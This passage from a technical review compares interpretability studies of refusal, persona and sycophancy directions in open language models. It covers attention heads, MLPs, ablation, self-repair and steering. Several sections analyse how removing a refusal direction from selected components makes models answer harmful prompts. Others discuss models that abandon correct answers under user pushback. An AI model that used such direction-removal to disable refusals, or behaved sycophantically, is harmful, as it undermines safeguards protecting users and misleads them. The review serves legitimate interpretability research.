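| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 (48%) | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 (38%) | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 (29%) | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The results for the excluded components are the stronger evidence, because these components outnumber the selected ones in every model. In Phi-4-mini, removing the direction from the 18 excluded components had almost no effect on refusal. If all components wrote equally along the direction, this would have suppressed refusal at least as well as removing it from the 11 selected components, so the selected components must matter more.

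The results for Mistral and Qwen look less clear, but the complement probably doesn't account for all of the measured effect. In the rotation control described earlier, removing effectively random directions still gave about 11% of the full effect in both models, so the unmodified models may already answer about one harmful prompt in ten. If so, the complement itself has only a small effect in Mistral but still a substantial one in Qwen.

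Qwen's complement result suggests that refusal of some prompts depends on components outside the selected set. Siu and colleagues suggest that Mistral and Qwen encode refusal more redundantly. But redundancy between the selected and excluded components would produce the opposite result, because refusal would survive both interventions if each set could trigger it alone.

The share of the effect retained also depends on which intervention counts as the full one. The selected sets keep 90–96% of the attack success rate achieved by removing the direction from all upstream components (calculated here from the published test results). Against this baseline, Mistral's set no longer outperforms the full intervention.

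An intervention can also stop refusals by damaging the model, so Siu and colleagues measured general abilities. In Phi-4-mini, removing the direction from every upstream component lowered accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on MMLU and by 28.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Intervening on only the selected components lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 1.4 points. This second intervention also left the direction's smallest coordinates untouched, but they hold only 5% of its squared length, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of components.

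### The two opposing MLPs in Qwen3-4B

The selected set for Qwen3-4B includes the two MLPs with negative projection shares, at layers 12 and 14. Leaving them out of the intervention lowered the ASR by about 0.1, and a rerun of the search kept both.

The likely explanation is that setting a write to zero is not the same as giving it its harmless value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale that makes the difference clear. They take two matched prompts of opposite classes and place any replacement value $v$ for a component at

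$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ is its value on the partner prompt minus its value on the current one. The component's normal value has a dose of +1, and its value on the partner prompt has a dose of −1.

Take the earlier example of a block that writes 2 units along the direction on a harmful prompt and 3 on a harmless one. Then $m = 2.5$ and $\Delta = 1$, so setting the write to zero is a dose of +5 and moves the block away from its harmless value. On the harmful prompt, replacing the write with its harmless value adds 1 unit along the direction, while setting it to zero removes 2. A researcher might reasonably call either ablation a test of necessity, even though they push the model in opposite directions.

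Another possible explanation is that the share describes one token near the end of the prompt, while the intervention acts at every token. An MLP might write along the direction at the harmful words, and a later attention block might carry that signal to later tokens. Measuring what these MLPs write at each position on harmful prompts alone could separate the two explanations.

### What the search leaves undecided

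A greedy search makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead, so it may not find the smallest set of components to intervene on. Suppose attention block A writes a little along the direction, and MLPs B and C can each amplify this into a refusal. With the direction removed from all three, freeing any one of them doesn't restore refusal, so the three choices tie. If the search frees A first, it has to keep intervening on both B and C. If it frees B first, it can also free C and intervene only on A. The two possible results, {B, C} and {A}, share no components.

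On 55–73% of the steps judged by behaviour, at least two candidates came within 0.005 of the smallest drop, and the original search broke these ties by name. Siu and colleagues therefore repeated this stage three times per model, breaking ties at random. In each model, 8 to 12 components appeared in all four runs. In Phi-4-mini, nine others appeared in only some runs, so more components were optional than fixed. The test ASR varied by no more than 2.8 points within a model, which suggests that several sets work about equally well.

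The size of the set also depends on the stopping rule. The search kept 36–56% of the upstream components with a tolerance of 0.02 instead of 0.05, and 23–44% with 0.10. Relaxing the projection threshold in step 3 from 95% to 90% lowered the ASR by 13 to 20 points in three of the four models. This doesn't fully support Siu and colleagues' description of the ASR as staying within about five points of the main setting throughout.

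Tightening that threshold to 99% gave a set of 12 components in Gemma 2 2B, down from 13 at the main setting, and a slightly higher ASR (0.785 against 0.764). The difference in ASR is within the variation between reruns, but the smaller set suggests that 13 isn't the minimum. The 28–48% figure is therefore best read as the size of some sets that work, and refusal may require fewer components.

The search also stops at the chosen layer, though later sublayers may write along the direction too. The high attack success rate shows only that they don't write enough to restore refusal.

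### Circuits of readers

Cheng and colleagues added or subtracted a refusal vector in the residual stream at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of Qwen3 8B, and traced the change through the later layers.

They treated each model as a network of edges. An edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. Attention heads have three separate inputs: queries and keys, which set the attention weights, and values, which determine the content that the head moves. To score the edge from component $u$ to input $v$, they calculated

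$$(u-u^*)\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\nabla_v F\!\left(x+\tfrac{i}{T}\,\alpha s\right)$$

Here $u$ and $u^*$ are the component's outputs with and without steering, $x$ is the unsteered stream at the steering layer, $s$ is the refusal vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. $F$ is the score of the steered model's next word minus that of the unsteered model's next word. Averaging the gradient over $T = 10$ strengths reduces the error from using a single gradient when the change is large. The calculation covers the whole answer but uses only the positions where the two models preferred different words.

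They then kept the highest-scoring edges and held every other edge at its unsteered value. About 10% of the edges in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to preserve 85% of the vector's effect on $F$. The remaining edges preserved almost none of it. In Gemma and Llama, random circuits with twice as many edges as the selected ones preserved less than 10%.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 28–48% of components Siu and colleagues selected, because a circuit with a tenth of the edges can still pass through every attention and MLP block. Cheng and colleagues also tested the circuits on the same prompts they had used to score the edges, and measured the effect on fixed answers rather than on text the reduced model generated.

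Two trained steering vectors acted through nearly the same circuits as the mean-difference direction. Any two of these circuits shared at least about 90% of the smaller circuit's edges, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. Vectors with low cosine similarity can therefore affect the same downstream components.

### Patterns, values and MLPs

Cheng and colleagues then tested which inputs the steering vector acts through. To freeze the attention patterns, they ran the model without steering at each step, recorded its attention weights, and imposed these weights on the steered run. They froze the value vectors in the same way. In two further experiments, they subtracted the steering vector during the steered run, from the inputs that produce the values in one and from the MLP inputs in the other.

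The losses below are average changes in ASR, in percentage points, over three models and two tasks (inducing refusal and suppressing it).

| Intervention | What it blocks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention patterns | Direct and indirect effects on the patterns | 8.8 |
| Freeze value vectors | Direct and indirect effects on the values | 64.0 |
| Subtract the vector from value inputs | Direct effect on the values | 47.0 |
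| Subtract the vector from MLP inputs | Direct effect on the MLPs | 45.2 |

The direct effects of values and MLPs are practically equal, at 47 and 45 points. The 64 points for values isn't comparable to the 45 for MLPs, because freezing the values blocks both the vector and everything that earlier steered heads and MLPs have added in response to it, while subtracting the vector from the MLP inputs blocks only the vector. If an earlier head has turned the vector into 3 units of some other signal, the MLPs still receive those 3 units. Cheng and colleagues didn't freeze the MLPs, so the table has no MLP figure to compare with the 64.

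The averages also hide large differences between models. Blocking the direct effect on the MLPs did more harm than blocking it on the values when suppressing refusal in Llama (76 points against 38) and when inducing it in Qwen (60 against 17). The values mattered more in the other four cases. About half of the highest-scoring edges in each model lead into MLPs, compared with 16–32% into values. Attention is an important route for the vector, but these results don't show that it is the main one.

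The small loss from freezing the patterns is partly a consequence of how the researchers steered. They added the same vector at every token. Let $u$ now stand for what a head's value and output matrices make of that vector. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to one, so

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j+u) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j + u$$

where $v_j$ is what the head would otherwise take from token $j$. The head adds $u$ whatever it attends to. Cheng and colleagues derive this result with normalisation included, which changes the size of the added term but not its direction. When a model refuses without steering, the evidence of harm lies at particular tokens, and heads have to attend to those tokens to pick it up. Attention patterns may therefore matter much more for ordinary refusals than the 8.8 points suggest.

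### A reasoning vector that acts through the MLP

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* found a different balance between attention and MLPs for vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. The researchers trained the vectors with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and added them to the residual stream just before the last layer. They then bypassed that layer's attention block by adding the vector after it. This preserved more than half of the accuracy gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 70% in Llama 3.1 8B. A new vector trained at the later point matched the original in both models. They conclude that the vector acts mainly through the MLP and directly on the word scores.

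Attention also mattered in Qwen, where adding the original vector only to the value input of one head recovered the rest of the gain. But that head was just adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, as in the equation above, so a suitable vector added after the attention block could have the same effect.

The contrast with refusal may be due more to the layer at which each vector was added than to the behaviour it steers. Only one layer followed the reasoning vector, so no later attention block could respond to the MLP's output. Each refusal vector passed through at least ten more layers. In both studies, changes to queries and keys contributed little. A proper comparison would add refusal and reasoning vectors at the same layer of the same model and block the same inputs.

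### Redundancy and self-repair

A component may contribute substantially to refusal even if ablating it has little effect. The outputs of other components may already be enough to produce refusal, which is redundancy, or they may change to compensate for the ablation, which researchers call self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) described self-repair in factual recall. When the researchers knocked out one attention layer, the effect of another increased and partly compensated for the loss. They found this surprising because layers are never knocked out in normal use, so there is no obvious reason for a model to have this ability.

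One can measure self-repair by comparing the direct contribution that an ablation removes with the actual change in the output. If a head directly adds 3 units to the score of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 1, the rest of the model has made up 2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for every attention head in Pythia-1B, using the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, out of a million tokens from the model's training data. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so ablating them still made a small, noticeable difference.

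The effect can be large when several components compensate together. In a well-known test, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help it produce "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating all three changes the correct name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating the three main heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

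Single ablations are also poor at finding such backup heads. The study's method ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage is done.

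Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backup components switch on when the main one is ablated. They argue that the compensating components oppose the main one all along, and that ablation only ends this opposition. A single ablation can't distinguish the two explanations. In a hypothetical example, component A writes 10 units in each of two models. In the first, B is a backup that writes 5 units only when A is absent. In the second, B is a counterweight that always writes −0.5 times A's output. Ablating A lowers the combined output by 5 units in both models.

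| | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total if B is a backup | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total if B is a counterweight | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the total by 5 units in both models, which is half of what A writes. Removing B from each intact model distinguishes the two, because the total rises only in the model where B was counteracting A.

To test their view, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP units carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They varied the dose of the signal in these units in small steps and measured how much later components contributed. The contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, whereas that of a counterweight should change in proportion to the dose. Of 81 later components, 68 had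 a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that, at least on this task, much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights that were already opposing other components. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for true and false, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. In the GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern. The other three did not, so some true backups may also exist.

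Neither account has had a comparable test on refusal. The six heads in Llama 2 may have been dispensable because other components already wrote enough along the refusal direction, because backup components compensated, or because components that write against the direction did so less. Siu and colleagues saw something similar at the start of their behavioural pruning, when leaving any single component out of the intervention made almost no difference. Their result can be explained without self-repair. If refusal requires 4 units along the direction and no component writes more than 2, then unblocking one component while the others remain blocked can't restore refusal.

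Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring what every other sublayer writes along the refusal direction before and after an ablation. If those writes stay the same and the model still refuses, the ablated component was redundant. If they change, ablating the sublayers whose writes changed in the otherwise intact model would show whether they had been inactive or had been suppressing refusal.

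## Do persona and sycophancy directions give the same picture?

Attention seems to play a larger role in studies of personas and sycophancy than in studies of refusal. In several models, changing a few attention heads was enough to alter a persona or reduce sycophancy, while steering at MLP outputs did little. But the comparisons between attention and MLPs were not always fair, and some studies hardly tested MLPs.

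### Six personas and one attention layer

*Steering at the Source* covers six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist). The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct system prompts that asked for either the persona or neutral behaviour. Each persona direction is the mean difference in activations between the two cases over the response, measured at the input or output of an attention or MLP block.

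At the inputs, which carry the normalised residual stream, the direction changed gradually through the early layers. It turned sharply after the attention block in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, then stayed nearly constant to the end of the model. Average activations on general questions shifted at different layers, so the turn isn't just a change that happens for all text at that depth.

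To find the heads responsible, the researchers used the score described earlier, which compares each head's contribution with its own block's output:

$$\text{score}_{\ell,h} = \big(\Delta o_{\ell,h}\,W^O_{\ell,h}\big)\cdot \Delta a_\ell$$

The same three heads led for all six personas in Qwen's layer 20, and another three did so in Llama's layer 14. For hallucination in Qwen, however, steering worked best at layer 19, through three other heads. (The settings for Llama list both a head 0 and a head 32, which can't both exist in a layer of 32 heads, so at least one label is wrong.)

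A head could score highly just because the vector it writes is long. The researchers therefore replaced the dot product with cosine similarity, and the same heads ranked highest. This doesn't fully remove the effect of length, because the attention output includes each head's own vector. Suppose three heads write vectors of length 3, 1 and 1, all at right angles. Their sum has length 3.3, and their cosines with it are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.30, so the longest vector still scores highest. Comparing each head with the sum of the other heads would avoid this problem.

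The ablations are better evidence. The researchers prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then also in layers 15 and 19. The persona scores fell sharply, but coherence and accuracy on MMLU held steady. Removing random heads had no such effect. The pattern in Llama was similar. Removing high-scoring heads in Qwen's layers 24 and 18 barely changed the persona scores, but if the researchers removed those heads last, the scores had little room left to fall. Because the ablations covered three layers, they don't show that three heads in one layer control a persona by themselves.

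### Unequal lengths in the layer-by-layer test

The researchers also steered one sublayer at a time by adding that sublayer's own persona vector, multiplied by 2.5, to its output. Persona scores rose substantially only when they steered at the attention layers they had already identified. Steering at MLP outputs had minimal effect.

The paper doesn't mention matching the lengths of these vectors, and its steering formula uses the raw mean difference. If an attention vector has length 4 and an MLP vector has length 1, a coefficient of 2.5 adds 10 units at the attention output but only 2.5 at the MLP output. The test therefore shows the effect of amplifying each sublayer's own contribution by the same factor. It doesn't show that an attention vector works better than an MLP vector of the same length.

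The sharp turn isn't independent evidence either, because only a fairly long added vector can turn the residual direction that far. Suppose the persona direction is (3, 0) before an attention block and the block adds (0, 4). The new direction, (3, 4), is at 53 degrees to the old one, and the added vector is longer than the vector it turned. A fixed coefficient would then push hardest at this layer. Both findings could follow from attention writing a large difference between personas there.

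### Comparing sites at their best strength

A separate experiment avoids the problem of vector length by trying many steering strengths at each site. Doubling a vector's length halves the strength needed for a given effect, but it doesn't change which combinations of persona and coherence are achievable. The researchers steered at five sites: the residual stream after the MLP, the stream after attention, the attention output, the three leading heads, and those heads together with others that write against the attention vector. They tried 11 to 13 strengths per site, and more where the persona score had not yet peaked.

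The comparison has to include coherence because strong steering can ruin the text. GPT-4.1-mini scored both persona and coherence from 0 to 100, and its judgements agreed with those of three people in over 90% of paired comparisons. In one example of a humorous answer from Qwen, raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 lifted the persona score from 87.9 to 91.2 but cut coherence from 78.3 to 45.6. At a strength of 2.5, coherence was 0.3. This loss would not have shown up in MMLU accuracy, which dropped by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent.

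The researchers condensed each site's results into one number. Let $t(c)$ be the highest persona score at any strength that keeps coherence at $c$ or above. Then

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{c_{\max}-80}\int_{80}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\,dc$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest coherence that every site can reach. For example, suppose that $c_{\max}$ is 95 and three strengths give persona scores of 20, 50 and 90 with coherence of 95, 88 and 60. The best score is 50 for coherence between 80 and 88, and 20 from there to 95, so the average is 36. The third strength doesn't count because its text is too incoherent.

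Steering the three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. In the other three Llama conditions, which tried to make the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, steering the stream after attention did best. The next table gives examples from a second version of the score, which is based on the lower edge of each site's results. Higher scores are better.

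| Task | Stream after MLP | Stream after attention | Attention output | Three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add humour, Qwen | 10.7 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 40.8 |
| Add evil, Qwen | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Add hallucination, Llama | 27.3 | 33.0 | 24.9 | 25.6 |
| Suppress sycophancy, Qwen | 73.2 | 83.8 | 80.6 | 90.1 |
| Suppress sycophancy, Llama | 42.2 | 52.6 | 58.2 | 90.6 |

Including the opposing heads usually made steering worse. When suppressing evil in Llama, the score fell from 99.8 to 9.4.

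Four of the five sites, all except the stream after the MLP, are mathematically the same place, although the study presents this as a comparison of where to steer. In Qwen and Llama, adding a vector to the attention output, or to individual heads before the output matrix, is equivalent to adding the corresponding vector to the stream just after attention, so only the vector differs. The stream's vector is the attention vector plus everything inherited from earlier layers, and the attention vector is the three heads' contributions plus those of the other heads. Leaving out these additional parts usually improved steering. This fits Bosco and Srinivasan's result for refusal, where the effect depended on where they estimated a direction and not on where they applied it. The study suggests that the stream's vector contains noise unrelated to the persona, which is plausible, but it didn't test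 other ways of removing noise.

The five sites don't include the MLP output, so this fairer experiment doesn't compare attention writes with MLP writes. It may also disadvantage the residual stream. The settings list one layer for each model and persona, chosen because steering the attention output worked best there. For Llama that was layer 14, although the study's earlier experiments steered the residual stream at layer 16.

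Two larger models gave less localised results. In Gemma 3 12B, the persona direction had several sharp turns, and steering the attention output worked at six layers between 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the direction had no clear turn, and the best of three effective layers (27, 32 and 39) depended on the persona. The contribution score was also a worse predictor of the effects of steering single heads. The researchers suggest that larger models spread a function over more layers, but these two models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture and training.

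### Reading sycophancy and controlling it

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower kind of sycophancy, in which a model answers a factual question correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user objects ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"). They trained linear probes on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B to distinguish dialogues in which the model switched from those in which it kept its correct answer.

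In Gemma, the best residual stream probe was at layer 15, with 99.6% accuracy, and the best MLP output probe was at around layer 10, with 97.3%. Probes on attention heads were highly accurate for only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers. If we went by probe accuracy alone, the residual stream would therefore look like the best place to intervene.

Steering gave a different ranking. Genadi and colleagues scaled each probe direction to length one and then multiplied it by a factor $\sigma$, presumably the spread of the activations along that direction, so its original length had no effect on the steering. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user objected.

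| Steering | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The MLP directions did no better than random ones. Steering the heads had a fairly steady effect across strengths, while steering the MLPs or the residual stream had an erratic one. Steering four MLP layers of Llama at once reduced the accuracy of its first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%.

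The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, of which the models initially answered 84 to 90 correctly (calculated here). On that basis, steering the heads reduced the number of wrong switches from 44 to 21 in Llama but only from 35 to 31 in Gemma, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison also favoured the heads somewhat, because the researchers searched over both the steering strength and the number of heads.

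The probes may have been detecting the wording of the answer rather than the decision to give in. The paper's example pair of dialogues is identical up to the second answer. If the other training examples have this form, activations before that answer are identical too, so the probes must rely on the answer's words and could reach high accuracy just by detecting an apology. Probe accuracy was already high in early layers, which fits this explanation. Activations that encode an apology need not have caused it, so changing them may not change the answer.

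### Heads shared with judging false statements

Genadi and colleagues found that sycophancy and truthfulness directions in individual heads pointed slightly away from each other, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22. They concluded that the two behaviours rely on different mechanisms. But Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that many of the same heads contribute to both behaviours. This single-author preprint covers twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

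In the sycophancy prompts, a user states a right or wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?". The other prompts ask whether a statement is true or false, a contrast that Pandey calls factual lying. For each set, Pandey ranked the heads by the raw norm of the mean difference in their writes at the last prompt token. The top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40–87%, with a median of 67%.

Gemma 3 27B, which Pandey left out of the main analysis, shows how badly such a ranking can mislead. Heads in its first layer wrote vectors about 100 times as long as those in other layers, so they dominated both rankings. The rankings shared 8 of their top 15 heads, far above chance, but the average cosine between the vectors a head wrote on the two tasks was only 0.06.

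Patching is a better test. When Pandey ranked heads by the effect of patching them, the two tasks shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama 3.1 8B they shared only 3 of 15, although the norm-based lists had shared 21 of 32. Across the three models, the correlation between a head's norm and its patching effect ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. Norms are a rough guide to which heads matter, and in Llama they seem to overstate how much the tasks have in common.

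Pandey also compared the shared heads with random heads whose output matrices had the same norms. Zeroing the shared heads usually had a much larger effect, though in Mistral 7B it was only 1.5 times as large. But heads with equal matrix norms can still produce outputs of different lengths, because those lengths also depend on the heads' inputs.

The shared heads don't play the same role in every model. Zeroing them raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% in Gemma 2 2B but lowered it by 61 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey reports that Qwen3-8B also kept its accuracy, but it was 50% before and after, no better than guessing.

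MLPs also affect this behaviour. In Qwen2.5-72B, Pandey ablated 16 MLPs one at a time and measured the change in the score for agreeing minus the score for disagreeing. Removing the MLP at layer 78 changed this difference by 4.7, about as much as zeroing all 51 shared heads did in Llama 3.3 70B, though the comparison is rough because the models and tests differ. Removing that MLP changed the shared heads' output along the sycophancy direction by only 0.36, so most of its effect probably didn't pass through them.

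### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

By contrasting right opinions with wrong ones, Pandey may have found heads that detect falsehood, as Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, point out. Their own experiments separate the user's opinion from the model's retrieval of an answer. They used three versions of each multiple-choice question:

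- a plain version, which the model answers correctly;
- an opinion version, in which the user says that a particular wrong option is correct;
- a label-swapped version with no opinion, in which the correct option exchanges letters with a wrong one.

The model chooses a different letter in both altered versions, but its answer is still correct in the label-swapped one. The researchers patched the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching began to restore the original letter only at layer 17 in the label-swapped run, but it had an effect from about layer 12 in the opinion run. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

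Patching single heads revealed two groups. Some heads before layer 17, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both altered versions, which suggests they retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. Ablating a few opinion heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement while barely affecting answers to plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads carried the opinion.

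The opinion heads in Llama 3.1 8B responded to more than the letter the user named. When the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user named a letter. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten were the same. Several of the heads specific to this case encoded the original, correct answer, and the researchers suggest that these heads suppress it.

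Genadi and colleagues used this kind of open-ended pushback, while the users in Pandey's prompts stated an answer. Pandey attributes Genadi and colleagues' finding of limited overlap with truthfulness to differences in prompt format. But the results from Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the model may use different heads for the two forms of sycophancy.

### Behaviour, token position, model and measure

The studies differ in so many ways that one can't attribute every difference in their results to the behaviour.

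| Study | Where it read activations | What it contrasted | How it tested MLP writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering at the Source* | Average over the response | System prompts | Steering, with vectors of unequal length |
| Genadi and colleagues | Apparently the second answer | Giving in and standing firm | Probes and steering |
| Pandey | Last prompt token | Right and wrong opinions | Ablation in one model |
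| Chen and colleagues | Last prompt token | Opinion and no opinion | Not tested |

Chen and colleagues' comparison of stated opinions with "Are you sure?" shows the effect of behaviour most clearly, because they kept the model and the measure the same. Pandey found another effect of behaviour in agreement on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, some of the same heads ranked highly for taste, factual sycophancy and judging statements. But the direction for taste was almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness, so the same heads don't necessarily write the same direction for each behaviour.

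Attention is prominent in the two studies that use the last prompt token partly because, as with refusal, that token is the same in both sets of prompts, so only attention can bring the difference to it. For the persona directions, the responses contain different words, so embeddings and MLPs can also contribute directly to the difference at each token.

But the persona study is also biased. Every persona contrast compares two system prompts, and information from those prompts can reach the response only through attention. Heads that carry instructions in general would therefore score highly for any persona. This may be why the same three heads scored highest for traits as different as evil and humour. Comparing responses that differ in persona under the same system prompt would help test this.

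Differences between models also matter, since the persona results are less localised in Gemma 3 12B. Within one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the persona and opinion results agree fairly well on depth. The persona direction turns at layer 14, and the user's opinion reaches the last token between about layers 12 and 16. However, no one has checked whether the same heads are responsible.

The measures differ most between these studies and the earlier attributions. The finding that MLPs contribute more than attention to detecting invented names came from summed projections, while the finding that attention is prominent in refusal came from the largest individual shares. None of the persona and sycophancy studies reports how much attention and the MLPs each contribute to the residual direction. Steering a few heads can be effective even if the MLPs wrote most of that direction. *Steering at the Source*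 already measures the mean difference at every attention and MLP output, so its researchers could calculate the shares by adding the embedding term and measuring the persona direction in the raw residual stream.
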